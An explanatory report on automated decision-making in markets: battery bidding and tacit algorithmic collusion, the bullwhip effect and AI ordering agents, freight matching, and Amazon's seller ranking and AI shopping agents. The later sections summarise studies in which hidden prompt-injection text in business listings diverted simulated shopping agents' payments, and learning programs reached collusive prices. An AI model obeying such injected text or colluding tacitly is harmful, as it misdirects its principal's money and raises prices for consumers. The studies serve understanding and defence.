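A battery has no fuel cost, so its program bases each offer on a forecast. A battery that charged at A$40 and loses 15% of the energy in storage breaks even at about A$47. But if the forecast price for 6 p.m. is A$300, selling at A$120 at 4 p.m. would be a mistake, and a sensible program would offer the energy at close to A$300 all afternoon. A regulator who sees that offer cannot easily tell a prudent forecast from an attempt to hold back supply and raise the price.

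The immediate feedback loop is mostly stabilising. Batteries buy power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, which narrows the price gap and reduces what the next battery can earn. Trouble can arise if many programs rely on the same forecast. The market operator publishes expected prices, and if these show a peak at 6 p.m., the batteries may all save their energy for that time. The peak then disappears, and a shortage may appear at 5.30 instead. This is the same effect as in the traffic forecast example from the theory of performative prediction.

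### Could bidding programs learn to collude?

Uniform prices can reward high offers even without collusion. In the worked example, suppose that two owners in zone B each have 60 MW that costs €80 to run, and the zone needs 70 MW from them. If both offer at €80, neither makes a profit. If one offers at €200, the program takes all 60 MW from the other and the remaining 10 MW from the high bidder, whose offer sets the price for both at €200. The high bidder makes a profit of €1,200 an hour and the rival makes €7,200. With a third owner of the same size, any two could meet the demand, so a single owner offering at €200 would sell nothing and the price would stay at €80. At least two owners would have to offer at €200 to raise the price, and each of them could sell more by slightly undercutting the other. Under tacit collusion, they learn not to do so without any agreement.

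In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated this problem with a few independent learning programs that bought and sold energy stored in batteries, using only past prices and their own profits. The programs quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive, although they could not communicate. Abada and Lambin attribute much of this to poor exploration, because the programs settled on profitable strategies before they had properly tried competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a similar "artificial stupidity" among simulated share traders, and experiments with retail pricing programs have produced comparable results. Abada and Lambin also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs learned.

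Electricity markets have features that could make it easier for algorithms to learn to collude. The same few firms bid in the same auction every day, and Australia publishes everyone's offers the day after. However, publishing the offers also helps investigators, and real markets have changing weather, plant failures and new competitors, which could make collusion harder to learn. The simulations show that collusion is possible with simple learning methods, but nobody has demonstrated it among automated battery bidders in a real market.

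Some markets limit the damage by checking offers. PJM tests whether it could meet demand without a given supplier and the two largest others. Its capacity market has failed this test in nearly every auction since 2007, so PJM caps the offers of existing plants. Such a cap works well for a gas plant with known costs but is much harder to set for a battery, whose cost has to be forecast.

### The European duty to notify

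The European Union instead tries to find out who uses these programs. A revision of REMIT, its main law against manipulation in wholesale energy markets, took effect in May 2024 and added rules on algorithmic trading. The rules apply when an algorithm determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. They cover fixed formulas as well as programs that learn.

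A firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. It must test and monitor its systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and have a plan for failures. The national regulator can demand a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests, and the firm must keep records for five years.

These duties work better for dealing with a faulty program at one company than with an effect that arises between companies. Each firm can truthfully describe a strategy that contains no agreement to collude, because the high prices come from how the firms' strategies interact. A regulator could still compare the notifications to see, for example, whether many battery owners rely on one supplier's software. The law makes this comparison possible but does not require it.

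### Who may change the programs

| Program | Who may change it | Who monitors it |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemia | Exchanges and grid operators propose changes to its governing rules, and ACER decides | ACER and national regulators, with yearly reports from the exchanges |
| Texas price formula | ERCOT proposes changes, and the state commission approves or orders them | Potomac Economics and the commission |
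| PJM's capacity auction | PJM or a complainant applies to FERC, which decides | Monitoring Analytics and FERC |
| Australia's five-minute dispatch | Anyone may request a rule change, and the Australian Energy Market Commission decides | The Australian Energy Regulator |
| A trader's bidding software | The trader or its supplier | The trader, and energy regulators through market data and requests for information |

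The speed of change varies widely. The Texas commission changed its prices in a day, and Governor Shapiro's complaint led to a cap in about four months. European changes are slower. Grid operators and exchanges want Euphemia to allocate reserve capacity together with energy, but they concede in their *Explanatory note* on the necessary amendments that this needs far more research and development. Meanwhile, the exchanges report on the algorithm's performance each year, as in the All NEMO Committee's *All NEMOs publish CACM Annual Report 2024 on intraday and day-ahead coupling* (2025).

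Market rules that are easy to challenge also create uncertainty for investors. In November 2026 the utility company Exelon asked FERC to order PJM to adopt a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year instead of years ahead (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). A prompt auction would rely less on distant forecasts of data-centre demand, but it would give builders even less notice of what a new plant will earn. A company deciding this winter whether to build a plant cannot know which of the two auction designs will determine its revenue.

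## Automated ordering in supply chains

In a supply chain, the shop, the wholesaler and the manufacturer each run their own ordering software, unlike in an electricity market, where one program receives every offer and balances the whole grid. Each firm's software usually has data only on that firm's stock and the orders its customers send. Even when every program orders sensibly, firms further up the chain can receive orders that swing far more than consumer purchases do. Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed this with Pampers nappies and named it the bullwhip effect, as Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect*.

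### From a forecast to an order

A common type of replenishment software follows an order-up-to rule. Each week it forecasts demand and calculates a target stock:

target = L × forecast weekly demand + safety stock.

L is the lead time in weeks, including the week until the next order. The software then orders the difference between the target and what the firm already has in stock or on order.

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a week, forecasts sales by averaging the last four weeks, and aims to have twice the weekly forecast in stock or on order. One week it sells 120. The forecast rises to 105 and the target rises by 10, so the shop orders 130 units, 120 to replace what it sold and 10 to reach the new target. If sales then return to 100, the busy week drops out of the average four weeks later, the target falls by 10, and the shop orders only 90. The larger order was reasonable, because the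 extra sales might have been the start of a lasting rise.

The wholesaler sees an order for 130 and cannot tell that customers bought only 120. If it and the manufacturer use the same rule, and orders reach them within the week, the effect grows:

| | Customers buy | Shop orders | Wholesaler orders | Manufacturer orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy week | 120 | 130 | 145 | 167.5 |
| 4 weeks later | 100 | 90 | 70 | 32.5 |
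| 8 weeks later | 100 | 100 | 105 | 122.5 |
| 12 weeks later | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |

Each column adds up to the same 20 extra units, but the manufacturer's supplier receives an order for 167.5 units followed a month later by one for 32.5. It might hire staff and then lay them off because a shop had one week of strong sales.

### How large the swings must be

The best-known formula for this effect comes from Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. If a firm averages the last p periods and keeps its safety stock fixed, its order equals

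(1 + L/p) × latest demand − (L/p) × demand p periods earlier.

When demand in one period is independent of demand in another, the variances of the two terms add up. The variance of orders is then (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand. Re-estimating the safety stock as well can only add to this, so in general

variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

For L = 2 and p = 4, this gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. In *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, Simchi-Levi adds a term for safety stock when demand is normally distributed. This would raise the figure to 3 for a firm that holds two standard deviations of safety stock.

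If each firm sees only the orders from the firm below it, the bounds multiply. If the shop shares its sales figures with everyone, Chen and colleagues show that the lead times add up instead, and L in the formula becomes the total lead time so far. With L = 2 and p = 4 at every stage, the ratios are:

| Stage | Sales figures not shared (at least) | Sales figures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
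| 2 | 6.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 39.1 | 13 |

Sharing data cuts the variance of the fourth firm's orders by at least two-thirds but leaves it 13 times that of customer demand. The calculation assumes fixed lead times, the same forecasting method everywhere and free returns of surplus stock. Multiplying the bounds can understate the amplification. In the worked example, each firm's orders rise and then fall exactly four weeks later, the gap that the next firm's formula amplifies most. Order variance there is about 7.4, 24 and 83 times that of customer demand at the second, third and fourth stages.

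Smoothing the forecast reduces amplification more than sharing data does. Averaging 20 weeks of demand instead of four lowers the first ratio from 2.5 to 1.22, and a firm that never changed its target would not amplify demand. But either approach would respond slowly to a real change in demand. Besides forecasting and lead times, Chen and colleagues list three causes of amplification: batch ordering, price promotions, and inflated orders from customers who expect a shortage.

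### The beer game

An order-up-to rule at least counts the goods already on order. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) found that people often fail to do this when they play the beer game, a board game in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player orders beer from the next firm up, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case owed to a customer costs $1. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. The only change during the game is that customer demand rises from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week.

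In the 11 games with reliable records, teams' costs averaged ten times those of a benchmark policy. The variance of the factory's orders was 5.5 times that of the retailer's, and factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week. Using a statistical model, Sterman estimated that players took account of only about a third of the beer they had already ordered. He compared ignoring earlier orders to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes because you are still hungry. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers, and when he asked them to sketch customer demand, they drew large swings that had not occurred.

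When Sterman replaced the players with formulas fitted to their own decisions, costs fell by only about 5%. The formulas removed the players' inconsistency but kept their mistake. The benchmark used the same kind of ordering rule with better settings. Automating a firm's existing ordering habits may therefore save little, while choosing good settings can save a great deal.

Sterman also pointed out that real managers are unlikely to forget their own orders but do not know what their competitors have ordered, a problem that good software inside one firm does not solve. In markets such as commercial construction and electronic components, many firms can respond to the same shortage and discover only later that together they have built too much.

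### Ordering policies that learn

Large online retailers now train neural networks to set orders using reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) described an early system at Amazon in *Deep Inventory Management*. They trained it on two years of weekly records in a simulation that replayed past demand and prices and drew delivery times from a statistical forecast. The program could choose orders different from those actually placed.

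Past sales understate demand when a product was out of stock, so an ordering system tested at Amazon used page views to correct the records. If a product had 1,000 views in a week, 600 of them while it was in stock, and sold 30 units, the system would estimate demand at 50 units. This correction weakens the loop in which an empty shelf leads the software to order less. In a randomised trial on 10,000 products over 26 weeks, the system held about 12% less stock than Amazon's existing one, with no detectable change in revenue.

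Replaying history works only if the program's orders do not affect demand, prices or delivery times, an assumption Madeka and colleagues state. The assumption is reasonable for one product among many, but it fails when a buyer is large enough to use all of a supplier's capacity, because a big order then lengthens the delivery time for the next one. A policy trained this way cannot learn about the bullwhip effect it causes.

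*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) reported three later tests on thousands of products, in which learned policies changed inventory by −15.2%, +11.1% and +3.3%. The two policies that increased inventory also earned more, by 3.5% and 2.7%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that, on textbook problems, learned policies often perform worse than specialised rules and match good ones only after extensive tuning.

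Researchers have responded by building inventory theory into the networks, as in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025). The largest documented example is at Alibaba. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses a target stock level. A fixed formula then subtracts everything in stock or on order to set the order size. This design largely prevents the beer game players' main mistake. By October 2025, this one policy was ordering all the products that Alibaba itself owns and sells on its shopping site Tmall, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. JD.com, a rival, is at a much earlier stage. JD.com's new model managed 331 products in the same month, according to *ORPR* (2025).

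Alibaba compared the April 2025 results with a simulation of its previous software. The new policy shortened the average time goods stayed in stock by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in how often they ran out. The company estimated that this reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, from about 5 billion, and saved 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs. An earlier pilot shortened the time in stock by 9.5 days, but Alibaba had picked products with a lot of room for improvement.

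These figures cover the retailer's stock but not the effect on its suppliers. If sales stay the same, a retailer that lowers its stock by 350 million yuan must have ordered 350 million yuan less than it sold. That drop happens only once, but Alibaba also aims to retrain the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, and each new version can change many targets at once. Publishing the variance of orders alongside the stock figures would show whether suppliers are better or worse off.

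### AI agents in the beer game

Language models can also place orders, and researchers have tested them in the beer game and similar simulations. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four positions to an AI agent and compared the agents' results with those of more than 100 students from 12 Georgia Tech classes. Without any special preparation, agents running on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the students', and agents running on Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had costs 77% lower. The best configuration had costs 80% lower.

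This is less impressive than it sounds, since Sterman's simple rule with good settings cost 90% less than his human teams. The players and conditions differed, but beating people at the beer game is a low bar. The agents were also unreliable. Over 30 runs with identical customer demand, costs varied widely:

| Agents | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
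| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Long and colleagues use the term "agent bullwhip" for small differences between runs that grow larger over time and further up the chain. A small difference in one retailer's order changes the wholesaler's stock, which changes the wholesaler's next order. The differences grew even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, which suggests that the model lacked a sound ordering policy and was not just adding random noise to one.

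Two remedies did work: a spending limit, which roughly halved the variation between runs and cut the cost of the worst run by 45%, and training a single model on the combined experience of all four firms. Training a separate model for each firm on its own costs made the chain perform worse than no training at all. Real suppliers and customers rarely pool their cost records, so separate training is closer to what would happen if firms adopted such agents one by one.

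*MANGO Arena* (Amar, November 2026) tested three newer but small models, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, in a chain of four companies. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a textbook rule. Much of this variance came from batching. Two of the models ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of decisions and then placed large orders, although the game had no delivery charge to make this worthwhile. When Amar reran GPT-6 Luna with the same customer demand, one supplier's variance ratio went from 8 to 134. Three demand patterns per condition are too few to rank the models, but the instability is clear.

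A more ordinary failure in the same experiment could easily occur in a real firm. When a model did not return an answer, the software treated this as an order for zero units. In the first round this happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions, and a supplier further up the chain could not have told whether a program had crashed or demand had fallen.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) appears to disagree, since its language-model teams produced a bullwhip but their orders varied much less than those of human players. That experiment used transparent, idealised demand, which gave the models less to misjudge. All these agents were also smaller or older than the best current models, and a stronger model might calculate and follow the textbook rule.

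### When every firm receives the same signal

Sharing sales data reduced swings in the formula and also helped the agents. When Long and colleagues told every agent what customers had bought that week, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which a typhoon warning had the opposite effect.

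In a simulation by Joo and colleagues, a typhoon had a 50% chance of closing a port for three days. The closure would deprive the importer of about 12 units of supply, so a sensible precaution was to order about 6 extra. All four firms received the same warning. The language-model agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as the benchmark chain, and most stocked up even when acting as retailers or wholesalers, which the port did not supply directly. The warning lowered the average cost of the best conventional chain but raised it for every chain run by language models, although the increase was statistically significant for only two of the four models. Joo and colleagues also cite a simulation of drug shortages in which early alerts more than doubled stockpiling while total supply hardly changed.

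Sales figures and warnings have different effects because they give firms different reasons to act. A wholesaler that sees a shop's sales figures can recognize that a large order from the shop is mostly noise, so it orders less, whereas a warning gives every firm a reason to buy before the others do.

Shared software can synchronise firms without warning. Suppose 100 shops each sell 100 units a week and use the rule from the worked example. If their sales vary independently, the fluctuations mostly cancel out in the total ordered from their supplier. Now suppose they all buy forecasts from one vendor, and an update overestimates demand by 5%. Every shop's target rises by 10 units, so the supplier receives orders for 1,000 extra units in one week, 10% more than usual. Orders fall by the same amount when the vendor corrects the mistake. The evidence for this form of algorithmic monoculture,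 which affects physical goods, so far consists of arithmetic and simulations.

### The shortages and gluts of 2020 to 2023

In spring 2020, early in the pandemic, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for computer chips. Chipmakers gave the freed capacity to producers of laptops and other electronics, which people working from home were buying in large numbers. When car sales recovered sooner than expected, carmakers had to wait for chips, because chips take months to make and the factories were full.

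Retailers went from having too little stock to having too much. In 2021 they ordered more and earlier because demand for goods was high and shipping was slow. By spring 2022, shoppers had moved some of their spending back to travel and restaurants. The American retailer Target then held 43% more stock by value than a year before, partly because of higher costs, and it went on to cancel orders and cut prices.

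Lockdowns, government payments and closed factories, not software, caused the original shocks by changing what people bought and what firms could make, and managers decided to cancel the chip orders. However, ordering rules probably amplified the shocks. Longer delivery times alone increase amplification. Raising L from 2 to 6 in the formula, with p still at 4, raises the ratio from 2.5 to 8.5. When a supplier is already at full capacity, larger orders also lengthen the queue, which raises L again. The loop gain therefore depends on how close factories are to full capacity, so software that is harmless in a normal year can be destabilising in a shortage.

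Customers who expect rationing exaggerate demand by ordering more than they need. If a supplier fills only half of each order, a buyer who needs 100 units has a reason to ask for 200. People can do this as easily as programs can, and they did so long before firms automated their ordering. The size of the 2022 glut alone therefore doesn't show how much software contributed to it. To find out, researchers would need order records from firms that faced the same demand and delays but used different systems.

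### Matching lorries with loads

Arranging transport for the goods has also become partly automated. In the United States, freight brokers connect companies that have goods to ship with carriers that have lorries, and earn the difference between what the shipper pays and what the carrier receives. Brokers traditionally found lorries by telephone. In automated freight matching, software estimates a price for each load, predicts which carriers would accept the load, and offers it to them through an app or by email. Some systems let carriers bid, and others offer a fixed price.

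The software can gain by considering many loads together. Suppose two lorries could carry two loads at these costs:

| | Load 1 | Load 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry A | $900 | $1,000 |
| Lorry B | $950 | $1,400 |

Giving load 1 to the cheapest lorry leaves B with load 2, for a total of $2,300. Giving load 2 to A and load 1 to B costs only $1,950. Finding the cheaper assignment is the same kind of optimisation that clears an electricity market, but the broker's formula is private, no regulator approves it, and the broker decides how to share the $350 saving. Federal rules entitle carriers to see the record of what the shipper paid, though many brokers ask them to give up that right in their contracts.

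The share of the market that such software reaches is uncertain. Much freight moves under long-term contracts, which leave fewer matches to automate, and industry statistics count brokers and lorries but don't record whether a person or software made each match. C.H. Robinson, the largest American broker, said in 2025 that its AI agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including over a million price quotes. That shows heavy use at one company, but not every quote leads to a completed shipment.

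Automated freight brokerage could help or harm small carriers. More than nine in ten American trucking companies have ten trucks or fewer, and an app can find them loads without the need for sales staff. But the broker has more information about prices, because it can learn from thousands of accepted and rejected offers and a carrier knows mainly its own. If carriers short of cash accept $1,200 for a trip that costs them $1,300, the software may record $1,200 as the going rate and offer it to others. Prices would recover once enough carriers had closed, but the software would already have influenced which ones survived.

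Many small carriers closed after 2022, when freight rates fell. The main cause was probably the large number of new lorries that had entered the market during the pandemic boom. Automation did not protect brokers from the downturn. Convoy, a broker built around automated matching and valued at $3.8 billion in 2022, shut down in October 2023. The logistics company Flexport bought Convoy's software and sold it in 2025 to DAT, which runs a large online marketplace for loads, so a system Convoy had built for its own use became available to many of its former competitors.

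## Amazon's seller ranking and AI shopping agents

Amazon's software chooses among the sellers of each product, much as freight-matching software chooses a carrier for each load, and most shoppers buy from the seller it chooses. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon lists them on one page with a single set of purchase buttons. Shoppers who use those buttons buy from the seller with the Featured Offer, long known as the Buy Box. The other sellers appear in a less prominent list, which attracts only a small fraction of purchases, according to PPC Land. Amazon also competes for the Featured Offer, since it sells many products itself, using stock that its own software orders.

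### How sellers compete for the Featured Offer

Amazon does not publish its formula for ranking sellers. It tells sellers that it considers the price including delivery, delivery speed, whether the item is in stock and the seller's service record. Regulators say the ranking also depends on the seller's prices on other websites and on whether the seller pays Amazon to store and deliver its goods.

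Many sellers pay for this service, Fulfilment by Amazon, because it makes their products eligible for fast delivery under Amazon's Prime subscription. They also buy advertisements, since the Featured Offer is worth little if shoppers never reach the page. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet*, Amazon also charges a commission of about 15% in many categories. In *Amazon’s Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026), sellers said that Amazon's fees and policies had got worse since US regulators sued the company three years earlier.

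Amazon's response to lower prices elsewhere can lead a seller to raise them. Suppose a firm sells a kettle on Amazon for $40 and pays $6 in commission (15%), $6 for fulfilment and $2 for advertising, which leaves $26. On its own website, payment and delivery cost $6, so it can charge $32 and still keep $26. If Amazon's software finds the $32 price and withdraws the Featured Offer, the firm loses most of its Amazon sales. It could lower its Amazon price to $32, but it would then keep only $19.20 and lose money on each kettle if they cost $22 to make. It could instead raise its website price to $40. If nine-tenths of its sales are on Amazon, this is the more profitable choice, even if it loses every website customer.

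A rival marketplace with lower fees would then struggle to attract shoppers, because sellers would avoid charging less there. But if the kettle cost only $12 to make, the firm might well cut its Amazon price, and shoppers would benefit. The same rule can lower prices on Amazon or raise them everywhere else, depending on sellers' margins and how much they rely on Amazon.

Sales also lead to more sales. Each one adds to the seller's service record, and some buyers leave reviews. Amazon's search ranking depends partly on how often people buy a product, so popular products move up the page and sell more. This feedback loop is fairly weak between sellers of the same kettle, who share its reviews and can win the Featured Offer by cutting their price. It is stronger between different kettles. A new model has no reviews or sales history, and its maker usually has to advertise heavily or sell at a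 loss to get them. Over several years this favours firms that can afford to lose money at first, whether or not their kettles are better.

### The US case against Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, sued Amazon in September 2023. Eighteen states and Puerto Rico are now suing alongside it. No court has yet decided whether the main allegations are true.

| The FTC alleges that | Amazon answers that |
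|---|---|
| Amazon withholds the Featured Offer from sellers who charge less elsewhere, which keeps prices high across the web | no shop wants to promote a bad deal, and the rules protect customers' trust |
| sellers must in practice buy Amazon's fulfilment service to qualify for Prime | the service is optional, and sellers choose it because it is good value |
| Amazon crowds search results with ads, so sellers have to pay to be seen | the FTC confuses normal retail practice with anticompetitive conduct |
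| a pricing system called Project Nessie raised prices at Amazon and other shops | Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, did not work as intended, and ended years ago |

RTTNews reported that Amazon made the argument about normal retail practice when it asked the court to dismiss the whole suit, not just the advertising allegation.

*Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) describes the FTC's latest account of Amazon's pricing rules. The FTC says that Amazon's contracts prohibited sellers from offering discounts elsewhere until 2019, and that since 2015 Amazon has also used a mechanism called SC-FOD to disqualify an offer from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price on another site. The FTC and the states claim that the rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year, or about $80 per household. This estimate depends on what prices would have been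 without the rules, which nobody has observed.

The allegation about Project Nessie differs because it concerns Amazon's own prices. According to the FTC, Nessie predicted when other online shops would follow a price increase. Suppose Amazon and a rival both sell a toy for $20, and the rival's software matches Amazon's price. Amazon raises its price to $22. If the rival follows, Amazon keeps the higher price and customers of both shops pay more. If the rival doesn't, Amazon goes back to $20. This requires no agreement, and the rival may not know that anything unusual has happened. Cord Cutters News reported that the FTC called Nessie "a covert operation" that earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit.

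In 2024 Judge John Chun allowed the FTC's case to proceed but dismissed a few of the states' claims, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2025, Law360 reported the final dismissal of New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's state-law claims over an Amazon "price hike project", which was probably Nessie; the FTC's claim is separate. Law360 reported in February 2026 that the FTC accuses executives of using auto-deleting Signal messages to hide the purpose of the pricing rules. Amazon called the accusation "reckless".

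Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. On 25 November 2026 both sides answered each other's last major pretrial requests, and their replies are due on 23 December. The trial date may still move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to delay the trial, because a California judge considers a January start for a related trial unrealistic.

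In another suit, also unproven, the FTC and 22 states allege that Amazon manipulated its advertising auctions and overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*). If so, sellers have been overpaying for one of the main ways to enter the cycle in which sales bring reviews and reviews bring more sales.

### European commitments and a German finding

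The European Commission ended its investigation of the Featured Offer in December 2022 by accepting commitments from Amazon, without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Its preliminary view had been that the rules favoured Amazon's own retail business and sellers who used its delivery service. Amazon promised to:

- apply the same criteria to all sellers when choosing the Featured Offer;
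- show a second offer when it differs enough from the first in price or delivery;
- let Prime sellers choose their own carriers;
- stop using sellers' non-public data in its own retail business.

The promises on Prime and the second offer last seven years, and the others last five. The promises on the Featured Offer and Prime do not cover Italy, where the competition authority had already found in 2021 that Amazon abused its position by linking Prime and the Buy Box to its fulfilment service.

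Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, went further than the Commission and found an abuse. On 5 February 2026 it prohibited Amazon's price controls on other sellers and ordered the company to give up about €59 million in gains, according to Leaders League's *Amazon ordered to repay €59 million by German regulator* (2026). Amazon said it would appeal, and the decision is not final. The authority found that when Amazon's software judged a price too high, Amazon removed the offer or denied it the Featured Offer. It also found that one of the software's tests compared the price with those of other online shops. In the United States, the use of outside prices is still an allegation.

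The FTC says sellers raise their prices elsewhere, while the Bundeskartellamt also warned that sellers might have to charge less than their costs, as Jones Day (2026) reports. The kettle example shows how one rule could have both effects. Scale also matters because Amazon's platform accounts for about 60% of online retail sales in Germany, according to JD Supra's *German Competition Authority Deploys Novel "Profit Skimming" Power For The First Time*.

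According to Linklaters, the Bundeskartellamt argued that Amazon could get lower prices with less damage to competition by cutting its fees. In the kettle example, if Amazon's charges fell from $14 to $6, the seller could charge $32 on both sites and earn as much as before. Jones Day notes that the authority did not explain in its press release when a price counts as "excessive", so Amazon and its sellers cannot yet tell which price controls would be lawful.

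### A mock shop for AI buyers

A person can scroll past the Featured Offer, but an AI shopping agent looks for products on the person's behalf and may also buy them, so its own preferences affect which product is chosen. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured those preferences in a mock online shop. In each trial, a model received a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and had to choose one for a typical shopper. Over thousands of trials, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because the changes were random, the researchers could treat the resulting differences in choices as effects of the changes.

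They then fitted an equation in which each product has a score u, and the probability that the model picks product i is

e^(uᵢ) ÷ (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … + e^(u₈)).

With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label adds 1.06 to a product's score. This multiplies its odds of being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.9, so a 10% chance rises to 24%. The table shows how several changes affect a product that starts at 10%. The figures for the top row and the price cut are calculated from the published coefficients.

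| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% lower price | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The shop controls which row a product appears in and whether it gets the "Overall Pick" label, and for all three models both helped a product more than a 10% price cut. The models favored different columns, so no single position was best for every agent. Instructing the models to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. The effects persisted when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a plain text list.

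Sellers can also exploit these preferences. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three-quarters of the tests this made no significant difference, but one mouse mat gained 21.8 percentage points of market share with GPT-4.1. The same description had no significant effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a seller may have to write for whichever model its customers use. Only one seller rewrote its description in each test, and the advantage would probably shrink if every seller did.

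The results also allow a rough estimate of the loop gain from reviews. For a product with a small market share, 1% more reviews raises sales by about 0.42% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.74% with GPT-4.1. If reviews grow in proportion to sales, each rise leads to a further one, and an initial advantage of 1% eventually becomes 1.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 or 3.8% with GPT-4.1. The estimate assumes that every buyer uses the same model and that people review what their agents buy as often as what they choose themselves.

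During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the researchers repeated some of the tests with the same products. Although no seller had changed anything, the most popular office lamp and toilet paper were now different brands, and a Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The older version was slightly less likely to choose products in the top row, while the newer one was more likely to choose them.

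### A market with agents on both sides

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's simulated market of the same name, in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. The market had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one. If the purchase meets every requirement, the customer gains a fixed value, set at twice the usual price, minus the price paid. Otherwise, the customer loses the price paid.

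When the search returned the three best matches, the better models came close to the best possible result. But lengthening the list from 3 to 100 businesses reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time and usually almost ignored the third, giving the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times. GPT-4.1 did best in one test, but still chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third. This habit hurts the customer only when a later offer would have been better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that it contributed to the losses with longer lists, where agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and might hear from them first. If real agents behaved this way, businesses would have more reason to invest in quick replies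 than in better food.

The researchers also tested whether dishonest businesses could manipulate the agents. Some businesses claimed false awards, invented satisfied customers, or warned that rivals would cause food poisoning. Others used prompt injection, adding hidden text to their descriptions that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. The simulated agents could not learn from earlier purchases or leave bad reviews, both of which would make fraud harder to sustain in a real market.

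### Tests with newer models

Research suggests that position matters less to newer and more careful models, although their preferences still differ widely. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did and were less influenced by rank. Position affected their final choice mainly when a model was set to reason less.

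*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the advantage of being listed first as a price difference, which was at most 3.2% for price-sensitive models but more than 80% for two weak ones, Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B. When models looked at images instead of text, they chose almost entirely by position. That may partly explain why Allouah and colleagues, who mostly used screenshots, found that a place in the top row influenced Claude Sonnet 4 as much as halving the price. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) builds on those larger effects. Its simulation assumes that position affects an agent's choice far more than price and quality do, so its results may not apply to newer models.

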